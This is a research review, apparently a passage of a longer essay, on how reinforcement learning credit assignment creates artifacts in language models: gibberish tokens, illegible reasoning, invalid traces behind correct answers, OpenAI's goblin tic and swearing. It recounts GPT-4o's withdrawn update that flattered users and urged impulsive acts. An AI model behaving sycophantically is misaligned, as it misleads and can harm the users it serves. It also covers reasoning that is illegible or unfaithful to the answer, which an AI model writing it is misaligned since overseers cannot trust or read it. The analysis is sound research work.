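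Contamination and a weak prompt could explain why the scores rose so much, but they don't explain why code reasoning became more common when the reward was random. The increase in code reasoning matters more than the higher scores for understanding how artifacts arise. The best-supported explanation is that clipping strengthens what a model already does often. The evidence comes mostly from one model, which already used code reasoning in 65% of its responses. Clipping is much less likely to explain a phrase that was rare before reinforcement learning.

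### How the averaging rule changes length

GRPO as first published averages the loss within each response, so each token counts for less in a longer response. If four of 16 responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The table shows the push on each token, in thousandths, under this rule and under one that divides every response's summed loss by the same constant, here 1,000.

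| Response | Average within each response | Same constant for all |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +3.46 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1.15 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −0.38 | −0.58 |

The first rule gives short correct answers the most encouragement per token and long wrong answers the smallest penalty per token. This doesn't make all responses longer, because if length has no bearing on success, the encouragement and penalties for long responses still cancel when the model begins to write. The bias matters once the outcome is nearly settled. A model that has made a fatal mistake gets a smaller penalty per token if it writes another thousand tokens than if it stops, so training favours phrases that keep the text going. After a correct solution, training favours stopping, because a shorter response gets more encouragement per token.

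*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and warned that it may make wrong answers progressively longer. Its correction, Dr. GRPO, uses a fixed constant, as in the last column. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which is some evidence that weak penalties on long wrong answers are part of the cause. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as small in ordinary GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. It found a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses.

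The same rule can make a model leave things out. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose responses get longer with each object it reports in an image. Early in training, short responses were more likely to have a positive advantage, and their tokens also got extra weight. The combination pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

Another common rule averages over all the tokens in a group at once. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between encouragement and penalties then depends on response length. If the four correct responses average 500 tokens and the 12 wrong ones average 1,500, the penalties have three times the total weight of the encouragement. Averaging within each response first would make the two equal. But the ideal update also gives every token the same weight, so this imbalance doesn't by itself favour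 an irrelevant phrase, though it may make training less stable.

Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each set. They compared accuracy at the end of training on six benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Average within responses | Average over all tokens | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
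| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Separate averages did best in three of the four settings, though sometimes only by a fraction of a point. These scores don't measure how much padding each rule produced. Unlike a reward model that prefers length, an averaging rule can change response length even when the score doesn't depend on length.

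### Penalties on sound text in failed responses

A failed response usually contains sound steps, and uniform credit penalises them along with the mistake. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*, call these false penalties and argue that preventing them is an important function of the group of responses sampled for each prompt. If a successful response in the group contains the same sound steps, rewarding it makes those steps more likely again. Cheng and colleagues studied this cancellation.

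Training with one response per prompt loses this protection. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, and training compares its response with a batch average of 50%. The response then has a negative advantage 95% of the time, with no success from the same prompt to offset it. The effects on a neutral token still average out over many updates, but their variance is about five times what it would be if the baseline were the prompt's own success rate.

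Wu and colleagues filter tokens in failed responses to reduce false penalties. With this change, training on single responses was stable. It matched group-based methods on reasoning tasks and beat them on agent tasks. *TTPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in a method that applies GRPO only to failures, and penalises only the half of the tokens judged most likely to have caused the error.

Comparing responses within a group doesn't remove the problem completely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* found that the probability of correct responses sometimes barely rose, or fell, during GRPO training. It attributes this to penalising every token of a wrong response equally. These penalties could also change a model's wording, since making an ordinary phrase less likely makes its alternatives more likely, though none of these experiments measured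 such changes.

### What would remain with exact credit

If each token were credited exactly for its effect on the outcome, a phrase with no effect would get no update of its own, so chance could no longer shift its probability directly. Coin-flip rewards would change nothing, because no token affects a coin flip, and clipping would have no chance updates to distort. Sound steps in failed responses would no longer be wrongly penalized. The length bias after a fatal mistake would also disappear, because nothing the model writes after the mistake can change the result.

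Each of these effects therefore depends on coarse credit, but coarse credit doesn't always produce them. RLOO stayed flat under random rewards even though its credit was uniform, and Dr. GRPO removes the uneven weighting by length without identifying which tokens mattered. Larger batches and smaller steps also reduce the drift, so developers can remove much of the problem without solving credit assignment.

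Even with exact credit, the more common of two equally good options would keep its head start. The example with three words already used each word's exact advantage, and the more common good word still pulled ahead. Clipping could add to its lead. Luck would also still matter, because a model can only learn from the options it samples. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studied simple problems in which each attempt consists of a single action, so it is clear which action earned the reward. Some training methods could still settle permanently on an inferior action after an unlucky start. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) found that the ordinary policy gradient avoids this because it reacts more slowly to the actions it samples. But nothing in that method favors variety among equally good actions. A stock word could therefore crowd out its synonyms, as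 long as the model still sometimes chose a worse word in the same place.

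## What happens in reasoning text that is not scored

Reasoning text is useful for testing what happens when every token in a response gets the same credit. When a program checks only the final answer, the score can't directly favour a style of reasoning, but every reasoning token still gets the answer's credit. Rewarding certain answers can also change the reasoning before them, because the same parameters produce both.

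Few models give a clean test of what happens to unscored reasoning, because developers often add small rewards for format, brevity or keeping to one language, and many models learn from examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes close, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained the later R1 with a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but lowered performance slightly. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people switch languages too, so mixing alone may not be a sign of anything strange.

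### How much reasoning is hard to read

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, rated the legibility of reasoning from 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning, but their final responses were coherent. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be harder to read, and harder questions made the reasoning less legible.

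To test whether the models were using the illegible text, Jose cut their reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the illegible parts help, but a model that loses part of its reasoning on a hard question would probably do worse anyway. Removing the same amount of legible text would be a fairer comparison.

Newer models show the trait too. Stray quotation marks and the words "Ear illusions" interrupt plans for writing code in some GPT-5 reasoning that Sullivan and Koller reproduce from a test by the independent evaluator METR. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

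In 2026, researchers argued online about whether such examples are typical. The sceptics had read hundreds of transcripts from open-weight models and found mostly hurried but understandable notes. They suspected that people had picked the published excerpts from OpenAI's models for their strangeness. Researchers who had studied those models replied with counts showing that the odd words were more common in answers to difficult science questions than in safety tests, and that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. One of the sceptics then accepted that the words were common, but still doubted that the published excerpts were representative.

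The counts do not explain why reasoning from OpenAI's models looked so much stranger than reasoning from most others. Reinforcement learning might usually leave language readable, with OpenAI as the exception, or other developers might have trained their models' reasoning to stay readable. Most of them don't disclose enough to tell. The counts show that the odd words are frequent in some models, but not that rewarding only the answers produced them.

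### Gibberish that comes back during training

Meta's developers saw gibberish return late in training when successful responses contained it. To stop this, they discarded every response containing a token that was both rare and very unlikely in its context. Tokens are numbered roughly from most to least common, so they counted a token as rare if its number was above 100,000 out of 128,256, and as unlikely if its probability was below about one in a million. *CWM* reports that this filter prevented any increase in gibberish.

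This gibberish is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding whole responses can make an accidental behavior more common, but the run didn't meet the conditions under which accidents should cancel out. Some responses came from versions of the model up to 100 training steps old, and responses to the same prompt often ended up in different updates. Meta had also dropped the penalty for departing from the reference model, and that penalty would have helped keep gibberish rare. Division by response length can't be the cause, because Meta had removed it. *CWM* doesn't report how common the gibberish became.

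*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a newer reasoning model from the company Zyphra, also trained without that penalty. A random token, such as a Tibetan character, interrupts otherwise coherent reasoning, and the text after it mostly continues as though it weren't there. The team recorded the model's probabilities at these points and found that the most likely token was a sensible one, most often "the". The top three tokens typically held about 70% of the probability, but much of the rest was spread across a long tail of rare tokens. Each rare token is very unlikely, but 100,000 of them with a probability of three in ten million each have a combined probability of 3%.

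In the worst test version of the model, 19.9% of responses contained a flagged token. Excluding extremely unlikely tokens from sampling cut this to 0.1%. This is a useful fix, but a large drop was inevitable because the cut-off excludes almost every token the detector could flag. The drop doesn't show how the tail of unlikely tokens grew. Washbourne and colleagues believe that gibberish reinforces itself when it appears in successful responses, but they report no training run in which they withheld the reward for it. They also found a detector like Meta's too imprecise for removing rewards during training, although Meta had used one to discard responses.

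### Correct answers after invalid reasoning

Readable reasoning can also be wrong, and ordinary language is often too ambiguous for a program to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model writes a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells the search considers and those it has finished with. A program replays the trace and rejects it if any step is illegal. For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues trained other models on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search from a different maze.

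They then trained all the models further with GRPO. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on.

| Mazes and traces used in training | Correct paths, before and after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, matching traces | 79.9%, 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3%, 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Loops allowed, matching traces | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
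| Loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1%, 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

Models trained with GRPO found more correct paths in every case, but the effect on valid reasoning varied. On mazes with loops, the share of all mazes solved with a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, while the share solved with an invalid one rose from 11% to 50%. Newly solved mazes with invalid traces therefore don't fully explain the decline in valid reasoning. On mazes without loops, validity rose slightly, and by 5.5 points on one unfamiliar type of maze. These mixed results look more like drift than consistent pressure against valid reasoning.

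The test is also strict, since a single illegal step makes the whole trace invalid. If a trace had 300 independent steps, raising the error rate per step from 0.07% to 0.28% would lower the share of valid traces from 81% to 43%.

Traces can also become invalid without reinforcement learning. The models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) learned only from valid solutions to artificial mathematics problems. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of their correct answers on problems of moderate depth and 31.6% on the deepest problems tested.

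In ordinary school mathematics, reinforcement learning seems to improve the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers indirectly promotes correct steps. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were error-free, against 0% for the starting model. But a solution counted as error-free only if its answer was correct, so the starting model had to score zero. GPT-4o also correctly classified only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled solutions. On problems that both models solved, which make a fairer comparison, the share of error-free solutions still rose, to as much as 96%.

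These results are compatible. A wrong step in a school problem usually makes the answer wrong, so it appears more often in failed responses and training discourages it. In the mazes, the models trained on swapped traces found good paths after searches of a different maze, so an illegal step does not necessarily make the final path wrong.

### Four explanations for strange text

Strange text could be a leftover by-product, like the vestigial reasoning discussed earlier. It could be a useful shorthand, or the result of drift that nothing corrects. It could also help only by giving the model more computation before it answers. Changing the text and measuring accuracy should help tell these apart:

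| Explanation | Delete the text | Replace it with filler of the same length | Translate it into plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover by-product | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Useful shorthand | Worse | Worse | Similar, but longer |
| Uncorrected drift | Worse if the text carries meaning | Worse if the text carries meaning | Little change |
| Extra computation | Worse | Little change | Little change if the length stays the same |

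Real experiments give less clear results, because any edit leaves the model continuing from text it would not have written. The explanations can also combine, since a meaningless word might spread by accident and later acquire a use.

The by-product explanation best fits the gibberish in Zyphra's model, where the reasoning continues as if the stray token weren't there. It also fits the debris that Lou and colleagues found in successful responses. Jose's 53% drop suggests that the explanation is incomplete, but this evidence is weaker because the test removed more than just the strange words.

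### Shorthand

Reasoning can still work without most of its ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed every token that was neither a number nor a symbol, and performance changed little. It attributes this to the reasoning's main function, which is to store intermediate results. A model under pressure to be brief could therefore drop grammar without losing the information it uses.

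DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalised long responses, writes more tersely as its reasoning goes on, leaving out verbs and even spaces. But its abbreviations often save no tokens. In a puzzle about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. A later passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out.

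The model's occasional Chinese phrases sometimes contain a wrong character with the right pronunciation, a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing. Much of this apparent new language is therefore better explained as an imitation of people's rough notes than as shorthand. Shorthand is an even weaker explanation for text that repeats the same odd word several times.

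### Drift that nothing corrects

Language could also wander without becoming more useful. Even before its safety training, o3 used some words in senses of its own. Sullivan and Koller studied this possibility mathematically. For a prompt $x$, let $P$ be the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language, and $\pi$ the model's distribution. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

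One paper treats reinforcement learning as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't lower the chance of a correct answer, and the paper proves that the reasoning's drift from human language then has no upper limit. It treats supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as any sequence of models whose loss on the examples never rises. Drift then has a limit, because moving ever further from human language would eventually raise the loss.

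The proof shows which outcomes each kind of training allows, but not which outcomes are typical. On average, updates still neither raise nor lower the probability of a neutral phrase, and a penalty for diverging from the reference model would discourage large changes.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's model lost accuracy when the company discouraged it from mixing languages. But the result depends on their measure of drift, which covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Drift is infinite if a model never writes something that people sometimes write, including a wrong answer, so a model that reasoned in flawless English and always answered correctly would have infinite drift. They acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but still call it language drift. The theorem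 therefore doesn't show that a model must use strange wording to be highly accurate.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K with SFT and with DAPO, using five random seeds for each. Other models read growing portions of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. These readers were either three separate chat models or sibling runs, which are the same model trained by the same method with different seeds. In the last two columns, a negative number means that reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning (DAPO) than after SFT.

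| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility gap, chat models | Legibility gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible under reinforcement learning than under SFT, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. That is plausible, but three models that differ in other ways are weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't measure how far reinforcement learning moved the models from their starting points, because SFT taught them to copy worked solutions.

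Sullivan and Koller infer from the sibling runs that each run drifted in its own direction, as expected if chance accumulates. This inference is less secure. The SFT runs all imitated the same text, which should make their reasoning easier for each other to follow. The gap for Llama and Gemma was also smaller with sibling readers than with chat models, so the runs may have shared some of the drift, although the two groups of readers also differed in ability.

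### Text that helps without meaning anything

The maze experiments give evidence that text can help even when its content is irrelevant. A model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path 10.0% of the time when trained without traces and 83.3% of the time when trained with swapped traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces increased. They suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

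Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how meaningless text affects the answers of 13 recent models. The models had to answer without reasoning, either immediately or after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. The effect also depended on the type of filler, and a type that helped one model could have no effect on another.

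Filler could help because each token gives the network another set of internal calculations. It may also help a model abandon a failed approach by pushing that approach further back in the text. Neither can be the whole explanation, because in one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the network couldn't use information from the question while processing the filler.

Baherwani and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-235B while letting it write its own filler. After about 30 training steps on multiplication, it wrote mostly NATO alphabet words and the names of colours and fruits. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts at a problem was only 1.07 points higher with filler than without it, and the training produced no lasting benefit from filler.

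In this experiment, Baherwani and colleagues applied the advantage only to the answer, so the filler tokens received no credit. The updates still changed the filler, because the same parameters generate both the filler and the answer. A nearly useless habit can therefore form without uniform credit, even in text that receives none.

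## Habits of released models and what caused them

Outsiders can measure a released model's habits, but they can't see the rewards and training examples that caused them. The best-documented case is therefore one that the developer investigated itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

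### The goblin audit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked into them again.

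ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy. Its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of this, since a model instructed to be playful will use more playful metaphors.

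Mentions of goblins and gremlins had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was adding to them. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

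Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that the words merely turn up in tasks that earn high scores anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in score was or how many datasets it checked. It concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the published comparison shows only that responses with creature words scored higher. Those responses probably also had more jokes and livelier comparisons, and the reward may have favoured those. One could test this by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little fault in your code" in a high-scoring response and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

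Goblin mentions would increase under either explanation. If the word itself raises the score, training makes it more common wherever the model might use it, and would do so even if credit went only to the exact words that earned it. If only playfulness raises the score, training makes playful responses more common, and goblin mentions increase with them, but only up to a limit. Suppose 40% of Nerdy responses are playful and 5% of those mention a goblin. Making every response playful would raise mentions from 2% of responses to 5%, and any further increase would require training to favor the word itself. Comparing how often equally playful responses mention goblins early and late in training would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

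### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But it found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

The likely reason is that a network has no separate set of parameters for each personality. Rewarding "goblin" in a Nerdy response also raises its raw score in an ordinary conversation, through the coupling that Cheng and colleagues measured. The effect is larger when the model's internal states in the two places are more similar. When a model is about to name a small, annoying fault, much of its internal state may be the same under both prompts.

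This also explains how a habit can spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one personality. Adding a fixed amount to a word's raw score multiplies its odds by the same factor, whatever its starting odds. Suppose the word "goblin" appears in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.02% of the rest. If training triples the odds in both groups, the rates become 5.8% and 0.06%. Both rates roughly triple, but the Nerdy rate rises by 3.8 percentage points and the other by only 0.04.

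A lower score for goblins in ordinary conversations could have taught the model to confine the word to the Nerdy personality, but a reward that ignores goblins doesn't teach it to tell the two conditions apart. The essay *RL creates split personas* argues that heavy reinforcement learning splits behaviour rather than spreading it, because the model learns to adopt whichever persona earns the reward in each context. The essay reports no experiments, but its argument is compatible with the word spreading. Behaviour should split where contexts reward different things, and OpenAI describes no reward that worked against goblins.

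In other experiments, trained behaviour also appeared where it wasn't intended. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write software tools. Between the third and fifth training steps, code split into several helper functions tended to earn high rewards, because well-structured tools passed more tests. At the sixth step the model wrote elaborate helper functions even where this broke the tool by leaving no function with the name it had declared for the main one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an attempt to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing a special token, but other prompts could still bring it out. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), fine-tuned models that received a prompt for one behaviour also showed a second, unmentioned behaviour in 45% to 56%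 of responses, while models without the fine-tuning never did.

It is less clear what spread in OpenAI's case. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) sets out several rival explanations for such spillover. Training might teach a surface style, such as warmth or length, which then shows up in unrelated tests, or two traits might have a common cause inside the model. Ordinary ChatGPT responses may have become more playful, or they may only use the word more often. OpenAI published word counts, which can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

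Some other part of training could also have raised mentions both with and without the prompt. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A second run without the Nerdy reward would be a much stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### The feedback loop and the fixes

Developers reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which gave the habit another way to spread. The reward favoured a playful style, and some playful responses contained the word "goblin", so the word became more common in the model's responses. When OpenAI used such responses as fine-tuning examples, a model trained on them became even more likely to write it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal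 tics, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use, and the examples alone may not explain why the habit carried over. Reusing rollouts also means that successive models aren't independent, because one early accident could pass from model to model. A word is therefore less likely to be a chance habit if it appears in three unrelated training runs than if it recurs in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

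OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. It suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, a decline in later models won't show which change mattered more.

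### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

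The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse because the person who clicks is usually the one who wrote the prompt.

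Changing the mix of rewards can turn a penalty into a bonus even if no individual reward changes. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.2 from the score of a flattering response and the click reward adds 0.3. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the click reward has 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.10. If they are weighted equally, flattery raises it by 0.05. This may be how changes that looked beneficial separately could do harm in combination.

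In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. A model may well learn to please users sooner than it learns to be right, but Lambert's claim that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one is too strong, because the best policy depends on the weighted total of the rewards.

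OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of its checks before release measured sycophancy, and its other evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that training now rewarded, so a model that had learned to win clicks would also do well in the trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

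The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give some users early access to new versions to get their feedback.

The evidence for the cause is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and publishes no scores for flattering and plain responses. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so it didn't show whether the click reward was responsible. Still, OpenAI mentions no change in how training divided credit among tokens. A change in the reward would explain why the sycophancy got worse with this update, whereas coarse credit alone would not.

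### "Not this but that"

For most habits of released models, researchers can count how often the habit appears but have no access to the model's training. One familiar habit is epanorthosis, the classical name for a kind of self-correction, here one that denies one thing to assert something grander, as in "It's not a phone, it's a promise". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted it in human writing and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives the number of uses per 10,000 words. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if human and model texts did not really differ.

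| Genre | People | Claude models | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The models used the construction about twice as often as people did in speeches and much less often in informal answers. But with seven comparisons, a single result would need a p-value below about 0.007 to be trusted, and none of the results is close to that. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

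The counting software also adds uncertainty. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were real, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be nearly the same, at about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people. For speeches, the gap would widen to about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people.

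Boggia mainly blames raters who like confident phrasing, but also promotional writing on the web. However, the measurements include no pretrained model for comparison, and Boggia acknowledges that they can't establish the cause.

### Prose that is hard to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared the writing of 14 models with human writing. They measured features that slow readers down, such as long stacks of nouns, clauses that leave out an optional "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the asymmetry bites". All nine of the most advanced models used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than people did.

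Within the Olmo family, several features were rarest in the pretrained model, more common in the version trained to follow instructions, and most common in the one trained to reason. This suggests that post-training made them more common, but the stages differ in both data and rewards, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Clark and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Most events had two correct wordings, one shorter than the other. When the reward ignored length and there was no penalty for diverging from the starting model, the final preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. When they added even a small length penalty, every run settled on the shorter wording. The preference therefore varied between runs when it came from chance, but not when it came from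 the reward.

The habit also spread to phrases that training had never included, such as "sure that", where the model began to drop "that". Of the four unrelated constructions that Clark and colleagues tested, only one shifted, and only when training omitted the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This fits the idea that habits spread through similar internal states.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce compressed language, but the developers of the advanced models don't publish enough about their training to establish whether one did so there. The habit can also weaken. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though the measurements don't explain why.

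### Swearing in newer models

The evaluation company Vals AI searched for swearing in the reasoning and messages of 102 models across 200,353 runs of agent tasks (*Who Else Gives a F*ck?*, 2026). Fourteen models swore, all released on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models didn't swear in any of their 60,949 runs. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs, usually with "wtf". On one benchmark, it swore in 19 of 198 runs, while its predecessor from April swore in none of 198.

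Newer models also write much more, which gives them more chances to swear. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that a model from the company Thinking Machines used the word "fuck" in none of its runs of fewer than 100 steps and in 29 of its 370 runs of 500 steps or more. But the longest runs came from particular benchmarks, so Vals couldn't separate the effect of length from that of the task.

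Length is unlikely to explain everything. The company Fireworks trained Ember-1, a version of the model Kimi K3, to match K3 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs and K3 in 0.5%, though the mix of tasks may have differed.

Connor Frank, who wrote both Vals reports, doesn't fully understand why newer models swear more, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). His working theory is that developers now train models on harder tasks, so the models get stuck more often and frustrated language from their pretraining data resurfaces.

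Of the 33 graded runs in which models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", 29 failed. These failures don't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause of the swearing. Training makes whatever appears in failed responses less likely, but a stuck model will probably fail whether or not it swears. As with "Great!" in the earlier example, we need to compare how often stuck runs fail with and without swearing.

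### Why counts can't identify coarse credit as the cause

Before OpenAI explained why its models mentioned goblins, people had counted the mentions, but the counts fitted almost any theory. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the guesses. One was that a couple of raters had loved goblins and training had exaggerated their taste. Another was that goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about its own tendency to cheat. A chart of creature words in successive GPT models could not show which guess was right. OpenAI made progress when it compared the scores of responses with and without the words.

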